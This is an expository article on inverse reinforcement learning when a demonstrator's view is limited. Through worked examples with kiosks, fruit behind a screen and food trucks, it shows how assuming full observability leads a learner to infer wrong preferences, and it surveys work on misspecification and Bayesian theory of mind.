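# Inferring what a demonstrator can see: inverse planning under partial observability and its use in learning reward

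## Who sees what when a machine learns from a person

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what a person wants from a record of what they do, such as driving, sorting vegetables or prescribing drugs. These methods search for a score, called the reward, under which the person's behavior makes sense. They can work at very large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

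Any method that learns what a person wants from their actions has to assume something about what the person could see, and the usual assumption is that they saw everything. Suppose a woman enters a park on a foggy morning, wanting a coffee. Two kiosks sell the same coffee at the same price. The near one is behind a brick wall and keeps irregular hours, while the far one is always open. The wall hides the near kiosk until she reaches the corner of the wall, 20 metres from the kiosk, and there the fog hides the light in its window. She assumes it is closed, turns round and walks 100 metres to the far one. Cameras along the path record her position, and the tills show that both kiosks were open all morning. If we assume she saw everything, this record suggests that she strongly prefers the far kiosk or made a mistake.

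The woman is the *demonstrator*, the person (or simulated agent) whose actions are the evidence. The *learner* is the machine that watches her and infers what she wants.

### From wants to actions, and back

The *state* is the full situation at one moment, including the parts that the demonstrator cannot see. In the park it consists of her position and of whether the near kiosk is open. An *action* a takes her from state s to state s' with probability T(s' | s, a). The *reward* R(s, a) scores how much she wants what happens; where she simply wants one outcome, such as a coffee, the plainer word "goal" will do. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. Add a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, and the result is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which every action has a value:

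Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) V(s')

Here V(s') is the value of carrying on as well as possible from s'.

People do not always take the action with the highest value, so most learners use the *softmax choice rule*, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(β Q(s, a'))

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random. At β = 2, with two actions whose values differ by one point, she picks the better one about 88% of the time.

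The rule has two different justifications. In econometrics, as Rawat and Rust explain, the decision-maker never errs. She responds to momentary influences that she observes and the analyst does not. If those influences follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, her perfectly rational choices look to the analyst exactly like softmax choices. An early Bayesian version of IRL from 2007 used the same formula but treated the randomness as mistakes. The econometric reading therefore allows for a demonstrator who sees more than the learner, which is the reverse of the situation in the park. Neither reading accounts for something that the learner can see and the demonstrator cannot.

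IRL solves the reverse problem. The learner has the states and actions, usually knows T, and looks for the R that best explains the behaviour. The obvious alternative is behaviour cloning, which copies the actions directly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts the two using a driver at a junction. A cloned policy reproduces the right turn at that junction but can fail at junctions the driver never visited, where a learned reward can still help guide the robot. However, IRL is ill-posed because many rewards produce the same behaviour. In an extreme case from Rawat and Rust, setting the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of how often people chose it fits any behaviour perfectly, though this reward need not resemble the true one. The problem is a lack of *identifiability*. A reward is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out.

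*Inverse planning* is the name for a closely related practice that grew up in cognitive science. *AutoToM* (2025) describes it as writing down a model of how a rational agent's mental states produce its actions and then inverting the model. Bayes' rule does the inverting. For a goal g and observed actions a_1 to a_T,

P(g | a_1, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) Π_t π(a_t | s_t, g)

A goal is probable if it was plausible beforehand and someone with that goal would likely have acted as the demonstrator did. Psychologists call the human ability to make such inferences theory of mind, and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) treats it as equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL and inverse planning differ mostly by convention. IRL papers tend to estimate a numerical reward from many trajectories, while inverse-planning papers tend to compare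 how well a few possible goals and beliefs explain a short scene.

### Acting on a belief

Everything so far lets the policy depend on the true state s, but the woman at the corner of the wall had no access to s. The standard model of an agent in her position is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) defines a POMDP by adding three things to an MDP: a set of *percepts*, an *observation model* and a starting distribution over states. A percept z is what the agent senses at one moment. The observation model O(z | s', a) gives the probability of each percept when action a has led to state s', and it accounts for walls, fog, distance, field of view and missed objects.

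In principle such an agent could choose its action on the basis of everything it has done and perceived so far. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, however, so the model compresses them into a *belief* b, a probability for each possible state. The compression loses nothing that bears on the choice. After action a and percept z, the new belief is

b'(s') ∝ O(z | s', a) Σ_s T(s' | s, a) b(s)

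The sum on the right adjusts the old belief for how the world may have changed in the meantime. The factor O then weights each state by how likely the percept is in that state, and ∝ means that the results still need to be scaled to add up to one.

In a numerical version of the park example, the woman at the gate thinks the near kiosk is equally likely to be open or closed. While she walks to the corner, an open kiosk has a 10% chance of closing, and a closed one has no chance of opening. In the fog, she sees a lit window 80% of the time if the kiosk is open. If it is closed, she mistakes something else, such as a lamp or a reflection, for a lit window 10% of the time. She looks and sees no light.

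| Near kiosk | Belief at the gate | After the walk, before looking | Probability of seeing no light | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.15 |
| Closed | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.85 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.585, gives the last column. If she had seen a light, her belief that the kiosk was open would have risen to 0.87 by the same calculation.

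Suppose a coffee is worth 10 points to her and each metre of walking subtracts 0.05 points, ignoring discounting. Turning back for the far kiosk is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Pressing on is worth 9 if the near kiosk is open, but only 3 if it is closed, because she would then walk 140 metres in total. If she believes there is a 0.15 probability that the near kiosk is open, pressing on is worth about 3.9, so turning back is better. It stays better until that probability passes one third.

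The same figures show how much a learner's inference about her preferences depends on whether it accounts for her belief. With β = 2, a learner might compare the hypothesis that she has no preference between the kiosks with the hypothesis that coffee from the far one is worth 5 points more to her. If it puts the true state s into the choice rule, as if she could see the near kiosk open, it calculates that she would turn back about 3 times in 10,000 with no preference and 88 times in 100 with the preference. Her turning back then shifts the odds by roughly 2,600 to 1 towards a preference that does not exist. If the learner replaces s with her belief b and changes nothing else, the probabilities of turning back are 90% and 98%, a ratio of 1.1 to 1, so the same walk is hardly evidence of a preference.

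Published models fill in this scheme differently. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) treats the percept as a fixed function of the state and splits the belief into separate probabilities for where each object is. For ten objects with ten possible places each, the split belief needs a hundred numbers, while a belief over every joint arrangement would need ten billion. In the formulas of *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the learner infers goal and beliefs together from the actions, summing over the possible states. Both models build on the Bayesian theory-of-mind model of the cognitive scientist Chris Baker and colleagues.

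### Whose view is limited

"Partial observability" in the IRL literature can mean that the demonstrator's view is limited, that the learner's view of the demonstrator is limited, or both. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) covers all of this in one section, "Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability", with separate subsections for the demonstrator's view and the learner's. Titles and abstracts often make the distinction less clear, so a search for work on what human demonstrators can see will also return many papers on what robot learners can see.

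The limited learner is the subject of IRL "under occlusion". Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, have in mind a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a human worker on a processing line. Other workers get between the camera and the worker, and the camera cannot always tell a blemished onion from a sound one. Their method divides each trajectory into a visible part Y and a hidden part Z and scores a reward by adding up the probabilities of every way of filling the gap:

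P(Y | R) = Σ_Z P(Y, Z | R)

The method also includes a term for noise in the robot's perception. It learned more accurate rewards in less time than an earlier technique that alternates between guessing the hidden part and refitting the reward, and a physical robot arm sorted onions better with those rewards. In another test, a drone watched a fugitive cross a small grid of forest.

Bogert and Doshi (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, work on the same onion line. They use "occlusion" only for states in which the demonstrator is fully hidden from the learner, and they add nuisance observations from other people and objects in the scene. In a simulated grid world with up to 13 sources of nuisance, their model had only rough guesses about where each observation came from, but it did nearly as well as a learner that had the true trajectories.

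These are solid results on a real problem in robotics, but they don't address the case of the woman in the park. Both papers model the demonstrator as the solver of an MDP, someone who sees the entire state and acts on it. Suresh and Doshi's "observation model" describes what the robot's camera sees, not what the worker sees. Filling gaps in the record cannot help with the kiosks either, because the tills and cameras already captured everything except what information reached her.

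The learner's record can also be complete over time but omit something that the demonstrator could see. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors prescribe treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to those with high blood pressure, but the hospital's dataset leaves out blood pressure. Someone applying ordinary IRL to this dataset might conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors chose badly, when every doctor chose well. Osa and colleagues describe a physical example in which a person walks round an obstacle that the robot does not observe, and the robot learns to walk round empty floor.

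The demonstrator and the learner can both have limited views, and it matters whether the same thing is hidden from both. Benac and colleagues distinguish their problem, in a footnote, from the one in which neither the decision-maker nor the researcher observes some part of the state. Different things may also be hidden from each. For example, a doctor may see that a patient is pale and prescribe before a laboratory result comes back. A learner working from the database has the result, with a timestamp that is easy to overlook, but has no record of the pallor.

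The subject here is the demonstrator's limited view. Unless a study says otherwise, the learner's own record counts as complete.

### Not seeing, not noticing, being wrong, not caring

Even when the learner's side is modeled correctly, a person may walk past an open kiosk for several reasons, and these reasons belong in different parts of the model.

She may not be able to see whether the kiosk is open. If a wall blocks her view, each percept has the same probability whether the kiosk is open or closed, so the factor O is the same for both states and the percept doesn't change the belief she had after walking. In fog the percept carries some information, but less than on a clear day. This kind of ignorance depends on geometry and weather, so a learner with a good map and a weather record can compute much of it without knowing anything about her.

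She may also have a clear line of sight to the kiosk and fail to notice it, for example because she is reading a message or looking for a green awning when the kiosk has a blue one. The observation model can represent this as a probability of missing an object in plain view, alongside the effects of the wall and the fog. But the causes are different, so removing the wall would not help, and a learner that computes lines of sight from a map will wrongly infer that she saw the kiosk.

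She may also hold a false belief. Perhaps she remembers a notice that the kiosk closes for the winter, but the notice was last year's. The error is then in her initial belief or in her model of how the world changes (her version of T). A false belief is different from ordinary uncertainty. Her estimate of a 15% chance that the kiosk was open in the fog was not a mistake, even though it was open; if her figures are right, kiosks in that situation are open about 15 times in 100. Economists usually rule out false beliefs by assuming rational expectations, which means, as Rawat and Rust explain, that people's beliefs about how states follow one another match the actual probabilities. Other researchers drop that assumption and estimate the person's internal model of the world from behaviour. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) does this with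 simulated agents in a neuroscience task, catching fireflies in virtual reality.

Finally, she may see the kiosk, notice that it is open, and not care, because she prefers the far one or no longer likes coffee. Her indifference belongs in the reward, and this is the only one of these explanations from which the learner can infer anything about what she wants. A learner also defaults to this explanation if its model can't represent the others.

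### Sensory inputs in the 1998 definition

The original definition of IRL included the agent's percepts in the learner's data. Russell (1998) gave this definition in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Choi and Kim quote it. The learner must determine the reward that the agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, "measurements of the sensory inputs to the agent", and a model of the physical environment that includes the agent's body. Russell was also interested in partial observability in those years. In *Uncertain Learning Agents*, he remarked that AI had arguably "only recently begun to take seriously" the problem.

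The algorithms that followed mostly dropped the sensory inputs. Choi and Kim list six papers from 2000 to 2008, including one by Russell and Andrew Ng, that model the environment as an MDP. This amounts to assuming that the demonstrator sees the entire state, which is here called the *full-observability assumption*. Choi and Kim called it the assumption of an "omniscient agent" and judged it often too strong in practice, even for experts, who may be acting as well as their limited senses allow. They then built IRL algorithms for POMDPs. Others had avoided this partly because working out what a rational agent would do is far harder when the agent acts on beliefs, a difficulty Choi and Kim also faced. Seven years later, Osa and colleagues still described an expert who sees the full state as the usual premise of IRL.

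Some teaching material still assumes full observability. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that an agent moving through a three-dimensional scene perceives only what is in its field of view, but makes the assumption "for simplicity" and suggests using the percept in place of the state where it fails. This is reasonable advice for a robot that learns from its own camera, because its percepts are already recorded. But a learner watching a stranger in a park has no record of what she saw, and must infer it from her path, a map of the walls and perhaps a weather report.

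## How a wrong assumption about what a person sees leads to a wrong goal

A learner that assumes full observability must attribute any choice made out of ignorance to the demonstrator's reward or to random error. An example with two pieces of fruit is small enough to calculate how wrong this makes the learner.

### The apple and the hidden pear

A man in a canteen can have one piece of fruit. An apple lies in front of him and a pear is behind a screen. He can take the apple or go behind the screen, but if he goes, he cannot come back for the apple. His favourite fruit is worth 2 to him, the other fruit 1, and no fruit 0. The learner knows where both fruits are, starts by considering it equally likely that he prefers apples or pears, and uses the softmax choice rule with β = 2. The man takes the apple.

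With two actions, the softmax rule depends only on d, the amount by which the apple is worth more to him than going behind the screen:

P(takes the apple) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β d))

When he can see the pear, d is 1 if he prefers apples and −1 if he prefers pears. When he can't see it and thinks there is a 10% chance of a pear behind the screen, going there is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to him if he prefers apples and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 if he prefers pears.

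| He prefers | Can he see the pear? | Value of the apple | Value of going behind the screen | Probability that he takes the apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Yes | 2 | 1 | 0.881 |
| Pears | Yes | 1 | 2 | 0.119 |
| Apples | No | 2 | 0.1 | 0.978 |
| Pears | No | 1 | 0.2 | 0.832 |

A *full-view learner* assumes that he saw the pear, so it uses only the rows marked "yes" and calculates the probability that he prefers apples as 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.119) = 0.88. A *screen-aware learner* assumes that he did not see the pear, so it uses only the rows marked "no" and calculates the same probability as 0.978 / (0.978 + 0.832) = 0.54. Most men who could not see the pear would take the apple whichever fruit they preferred, so the choice is weak evidence of taste.

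The gap between the two learners widens quickly with repeated choices. Suppose he makes the same choice in ten canteens, each time thinking there is a 10% chance of a hidden pear. Each apple multiplies the full-view learner's odds that he prefers apples by 0.881 / 0.119, which is e², or about 7.4. After ten apples, those odds are e²⁰ to 1, or nearly 500 million to 1. The screen-aware learner multiplies the odds by only 1.18 per apple, reaching about 5 to 1 after ten.

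A learner can also treat whether he could see the pear as unknown. If it gives that even odds too, each row of the table starts with a probability of one quarter, and the last column adds up to 2.810. After one apple, the probability that he prefers apples is (0.881 + 0.978) / 2.810 = 0.66. The probability that he could see the pear is (0.881 + 0.119) / 2.810 = 0.36, down from 0.50. It falls because, averaged over both tastes, a man takes the apple 50% of the time if he can see the pear and 91% of the time if he can't. After ten apples under the same conditions, the learner's probability for apples is 0.87, or odds of about 7 to 1, far below 500 million to 1.

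### Ignorance that looks like taste

A learner that assumes the demonstrator sees everything treats an option he never saw as one he rejected. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a supermarket shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheaper packet with more peanuts next to them infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

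In one experiment, simulated people demonstrated routes across small grids containing lava. A robot had to infer how much each person minded lava and how much they minded taking a long time, but it was sometimes wrong about which routes the person had considered. Its loss was the reward it missed compared with a robot that knew. When the robot assumed the person had considered extra routes, the error was harmless on average if the person had considered the best route (a mean loss of −0.04). If the best route was among those the person had never considered, the mean loss was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the person had also considered routes that the robot left out. In one such case, the robot concluded that the person wanted long walks through lava, the opposite of the truth.

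The routes were random draws in toy worlds, and the median loss was zero throughout, so the sizes of the losses mean little, but their pattern is informative. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people consider many options. This advice is doubtful when applied to sight, because it comes close to assuming full observability, and Freedman and colleagues' own results suggest that it is safe mainly when the best option was in view.

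Limited foresight can have the same effect as a screen that blocks the person's view. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead and so reacts only to the nearer of two rewards. A learner that assumes softmax choices with full foresight infers that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one. Across random environments and a driving task, learners inferred rewards far less accurately when they made this kind of wrong assumption than when they knew about the person's irrationality.

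A full-view learner also misinterprets searching. Suppose a woman walks 20 metres to look behind a wall, finds a closed kiosk and walks back. At the park example's 0.05 points per metre, the round trip loses her 2 points. The learner assumes she knew the kiosk was closed. With β = 2, someone who minds walking that much would then choose the detour about 2% of the time, while someone who doesn't mind walking would choose it 50% of the time. The detour therefore shifts the learner's odds by a factor of 28 towards her not minding the walk. Steinhardt and Evans give a similar example in their 2017 post *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which someone travels to a café that has already closed and IRL infers that they wanted a walk.

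Some of this ignorance fades with experience. A newcomer to the park tries both paths for a week and then settles on one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study demonstrators who act badly at first and then improve. They prove that some methods can recover the reward in such cases and that no guarantee is possible in others. Their demonstrators approach good behaviour in the long run, but a person who meets a new patch of fog every morning may never stop searching.

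Fog also makes people cautious. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 5% chance of a stationary lorry just beyond the range of her headlights. She would lose 100 points by hitting it at full speed, and she loses 2 by slowing down. Driving on at full speed has an expected loss of 5 points, so she slows down. A learner has radar data showing that the road was empty. If it assumes that she knew this, slowing down only lost her 2 points, and a softmax driver would choose it about 2% of the time. After a few foggy mornings, the learner's simplest remaining explanation is that she likes driving slowly.

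The opposite error is to mistake a real preference for ignorance. If the man in the canteen saw the pear and took the apple because he prefers apples, the full-view learner's estimate of 0.88 is justified, and the screen-aware learner's estimate of 0.54 ignores good evidence. A household robot with this fault might keep bringing him pears because it assumes he hasn't noticed them. Several explanations often fit the same action. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. He may believe that it works, he may have picked up the wrong pill, or he may want the side effects.

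People may also have seen more than the learner assumes. In the previous example from Benac and colleagues, the doctors saw blood pressure readings that the dataset left out. The researchers' method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal, because a large enough change could make almost any action look optimal.

### Letting the learner consider false beliefs

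One remedy is to let the learner consider ignorance as an explanation for a person's behavior. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a learner that infers a person's preferences together with their beliefs, how randomly they choose, and whether they give in to temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, so a nearby treat can lead a person to abandon a sensible plan. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this, while a "sophisticated" person does and avoids the treat.

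Their scenes show someone walking through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, two branches of a donut shop and a noodle shop. In one scene, the person takes the long way round to the vegetarian café, past the noodle shop, which is closed. They may have been avoiding the donuts on the shorter route, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The learner's estimates of the person's beliefs and preferences therefore depend on each other. The walk suggests a strong liking for noodles if the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, but otherwise it is not evidence for or against one.

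The researchers then asked people to interpret the same scenes. In one experiment, 120 participants knew that the person had accurate information and had already seen that person choose the vegetarian café twice. They rated explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In another, participants were not assured that the person's information was accurate, and they wrote their own explanations, 40 of them for the long walk and 31 for a scene that ends at the more distant donut shop. The model's three leading explanations for each scene matched those of the participants, and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the change doesn't cleanly measure how much people rely on ignorance as an explanation.

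In a third experiment, 50 participants saw someone choose donuts twice and the vegetarian café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. That figure has a confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points, which includes an even split. The result is stronger evidence that people don't simply count choices than that they recognize when temptation explains a choice.

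These experiments show less about sight than the title might suggest. The model has a term for what the person perceives, but in the scenes the person's ignorance comes from what they believed before setting out. Nobody had to use walls or distances to work out what the person could see. The people in the scenes were also fictional, so the only test of the learner was whether it agreed with human guesses. Evans and colleagues name better tests as a priority. Psychologists have examined the role of belief more directly by comparing human judgements with those of a model that lacks false beliefs.

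### Why more data does not help

In the canteen, a learner with a slightly wrong model doesn't find the right goal, however long it watches. Suppose that the man prefers pears, can't see behind the screens and always thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden pear. In 100 canteens that do have a hidden pear, he takes the apple about 83 times and goes behind the screen about 17 times.

The full-view learner multiplies its odds that the man prefers apples by e² for each apple he takes and divides them by e² for each trip behind the screen, ending at e¹³² to 1 that he prefers apples. The screen-aware learner ends at more than a billion to one that he prefers pears. It learns almost nothing from each apple, but a man who preferred apples would gamble on a trip behind the screen only about 2 times in 100, so 17 trips are strong evidence against that preference. In general, a Bayesian learner with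 plenty of data becomes certain of the hypothesis whose predictions come closest to the observed frequencies, even if every hypothesis it considers is wrong.

The opposite error, assuming that a person sees less than he does, can be just as bad. For example, a man who prefers apples and can see every pear takes about 88 apples and 12 pears. The screen-aware learner wrongly treats him as gambling and infers that nobody who preferred apples would gamble so often. It ends with odds of more than 25,000 to 1 that he prefers pears.

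The unsure learner avoids both kinds of false certainty, but it learns slowly. After 83 apples and 17 gambles, it gives odds of only about 3 to 1 that he is a pear-lover who can't see, with nearly all the remaining probability on an apple-lover who can. A pear-lover who can't see takes the apple 83% of the time and an apple-lover who can see takes it 88%, so telling them apart takes many choices.

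The mistake may not show up as a poor fit. If the full-view learner can also adjust β, it can lower β to 1.6 and predict that an apple-lover takes the apple 83% of the time, which matches the data exactly even though the goal is wrong. The error appears only when the scene changes. If the screens are removed, this learner still predicts that the man will take the apple 83% of the time, but he takes the pear 88% of the time.

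Steinhardt and Evans make the same point with a longer plan. Someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, and a learner that infers the right goal but makes small mistakes elsewhere can easily do worse. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the first learner predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task instead of taking it.

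The post's one simulation is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious piece of work and does it on the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes rational choice plus noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the work. When she finally does it, the learner attributes the whole episode to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns almost to where it began. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring. The simulation therefore demonstrates the general problem for one human bias. The post illustrates the problem for limited information with examples like the closed café, but it doesn't measure how much error a wrong model of what a person can see causes in the inferred goal.

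### Which wrong models still give the right reward

Some errors are harmless, and there are theorems about which ones. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write f for the learner's assumed rule from reward to behaviour and g for the demonstrator's real rule. If the true reward is R*, then with unlimited data the learner settles on some reward R_h that satisfies

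f(R_h) = g(R*)

They ask for which pairs of f and g this always makes R_h equivalent to R*. By their looser standard, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same best policies. By their stricter standard, the rewards must rank all policies in the same order.

A learner that assumes the demonstrator always chooses optimally has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. A learner that assumes softmax choices can tolerate some errors. If the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally, this learner recovers the correct optimal policies exactly when the demonstrator's most likely action in each state is the best one. To recover the whole ranking of policies, it can be wrong only about the softmax parameter β.

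Under the looser condition, a wrong assumption about what a person sees does harm when ignorance changes what the person is most likely to do. In the canteen, the learner's "really best" action is the best one for someone who sees the pear. A man who prefers pears but thinks there is only a 10% chance of one behind the screen will most often take the apple, so the condition fails. If he thought the chance was above 50%, going behind the screen would be worth more than 1 to him and would become his most likely action. The full-view learner would then get his taste right in the long run, despite being wrong about what he saw.

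This applies the theorem to an especially simple case. Skalse and Abate assume an MDP, in which behaviour depends only on the current state. The man fits this assumption because he has the same belief in every canteen. The woman in the park remembers whether she saw a light, so she may act differently in the same state on different days. In the much longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) list partial observability among the extensions still to be done.

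Their results on T, the rule for how the world changes, bear more directly on false beliefs. In 2022 they proved that a learner with the wrong T or discount factor γ can't be sure of recovering the correct optimal policies, but they presumed that a small error in either would have a small effect. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), they showed that even a tiny error can have a large effect. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. However small the error in T or γ, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible, and two rewards that far apart have almost nothing to do with each other.

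A gamble shows how a tiny error can matter a lot. A woman believes that a door is equally likely to lead to a red room or a blue room, but the real chances are 51% red and 49% blue. The red room is worth M to her and the blue room −M. She thinks the gamble is worth nothing whatever M is, so she behaves the same whether M is 1,000 or −1,000, and no learner can tell from her behaviour which it is. At the real odds, the gamble is worth 0.02 M, which is 20 points in the first case and −20 in the second. The proof relies on pairs of rewards like these.

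These are worst cases, and real people may not have such extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the set of candidate rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the set still includes the true one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They support this with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate reasonably object that it is unclear how often one of the main assumptions holds, and that two rewards can count as close under the measure of error even when they rank policies in opposite orders. Still, the result gives a reason to think that improving a model of what a person sees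 is worthwhile, even if the model will never be perfect.

The link between behaviour and reward can also be learned from data rather than assumed, as in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025). The data would have to include people whose view was limited in similar ways. Behaviour alone is generally not enough to recover both the reward and the link.

### When the machine sees more than the person

A wrong goal can be harmless while the machine that adopts it knows no more than the person it learned from. Suppose a robot fetches fruit for the man who prefers pears. It stands on his side of the screen and, like him, thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden pear. If it has learned his true taste, it takes the apple, because the apple is worth 1 to him and a 10% chance of a pear is worth only 0.2. If it wrongly believes that he prefers apples, it also takes the apple, so nobody watching would notice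 the mistake.

If the robot has a camera that sees behind the screen, it brings him the pear, worth 2, when it has the right goal, but with the wrong goal it brings him the apple, worth 1, even though it can see the pear. That is less than the 1.17 he averages on his own when there is a pear, because he occasionally gambles. Better sensors increase the number of situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different actions.

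A machine that optimises the inferred reward will also accept losses to get what it thinks the person wants. In the park, the full-view learner came to favour the hypothesis that coffee from the far kiosk is worth 5 extra points to the woman. Suppose a robot with that reward is fetching her coffee from the corner of the wall. It can check the tills, so it knows that the near kiosk, 20 metres away, is open. After subtracting points for the walk, it values the near coffee at 10 − 1 = 9 and the far coffee at 15 − 5 = 10, so it goes to the far kiosk. By her own values the far coffee is worth only 10 − 5 = 5, so she loses 4 points each time she sends the robot. It is acting on a preference she never had, since she would have gone to the near kiosk herself on any clear day. A robot that had only copied her might have learned to do the same from a few clear mornings.

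Differences in planning can also lead to a wrong goal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers the naive and sophisticated planners that Evans and colleagues used. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one kind of planner can produce different behaviour in another, so a reward that accounts for everything a person did may still be wrong for a machine that plans differently. Skalse and Abate recommend inspecting learned rewards before using them, combining IRL with other sources of data, and choosing planning methods that allow for the reward being wrong. In the canteen, a few choices made with the screen out of the way would be useful additional data.

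## From scene to percept to belief to action, and back again

In the canteen, the designer told the screen-aware learner what the man could see and how likely he thought a hidden pear was. A learner watching someone in a street or an office has to infer both from the layout and the person's movements. The best-known method comes from psychology. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a computer model, called Bayesian theory of mind, that uses the path a person walks to infer what they want, believe and have seen. The paper compares the model's answers with those of human observers.

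In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) inferred the goals of animated figures in mazes, assuming that each figure knew the whole maze. They only sketched how their model might be extended to include perception and belief, then added both in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011).

### From the scene to the next step

The main example is a hungry student who leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Three trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots, and a spot can stay empty. From the office door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The observer sees both spots from above.

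The model first computes what the student can see from the *isovist*, the region of the floor plan that contains every point with a clear straight line to where he stands. The isovist changes shape as he walks round the building, and at some step it includes the far spot. He perceives what lies inside it and learns nothing directly about the rest. The observation model O assigns a percept probability 1 in every state that agrees with the visible part of the scene and 0 in all other states.

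The isovist overstates what the student can see, because it covers all 360 degrees, including the area behind him, and ignores distance. A cone-shaped field of view would be more realistic, although a learner may not have the information to set its width. In 2011, Baker and colleagues also allowed for inattention. Their best-fitting model gave the student a 10% chance of failing to notice something in plain view.

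He then uses the percept to update his belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose he sets out thinking there is an 80% chance that the far spot holds the Mexican truck, a 10% chance that it holds the Lebanese truck and a 10% chance that it is empty. His belief stays the same while the building blocks his view. When he rounds the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, the probabilities of the other two cases drop to zero.

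Finally, his belief and his desires produce an action. Each truck has a value to him, and each step subtracts a little from the total. The model approximately solves the POMDP to estimate the expected value of every available step, then applies the softmax choice rule. Planning this way gives value to looking round the corner without an extra term for curiosity, because what he sees there may change where he eats. Baker and colleagues give the example of a wall with a window that the student can look through but not climb through. If the window is closer than the end of the wall, the model will sometimes predict that he goes to the window first.

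### From the path back to the mind

The observer has the path and wants to infer the rest. For a single action, Baker and colleagues write the inference as

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B1, D) × Pr(B1 | P, B0) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B0, D, S)

P is the percept, so probability is written Pr. A is the action, D is the student's desires, and S is the situation, which includes his position and the trucks. B0 is his belief before the percept, B1 is his belief after it, and B stands for both. The right-hand side is easiest to read from right to left, the order in which things happen.

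Pr(B0, D, S) is the probability of each combination of starting belief, desires and situation before the student moved. The model spreads this probability roughly evenly over a grid of possible beliefs and desires, so none of the student's possible desires starts out much more probable than the others.

Pr(P | S) is the probability that he sees one thing rather than another, given where he stands and where the buildings are. It is calculated from the isovist.

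Pr(B1 | P, B0) is the belief update. Bayes' rule gives exactly one new belief for each percept and starting belief, so this factor is 1 for that belief and 0 for any other.

Pr(A | B1, D) is the softmax rule, and it is where the student's behaviour enters as evidence.

The two middle factors keep the observer from explaining every odd step with a convenient belief, because the belief behind an action must follow from a plausible starting belief and what the student could have seen. For a whole path, the model repeats the calculation at every step, using each new belief as the starting belief for the next.

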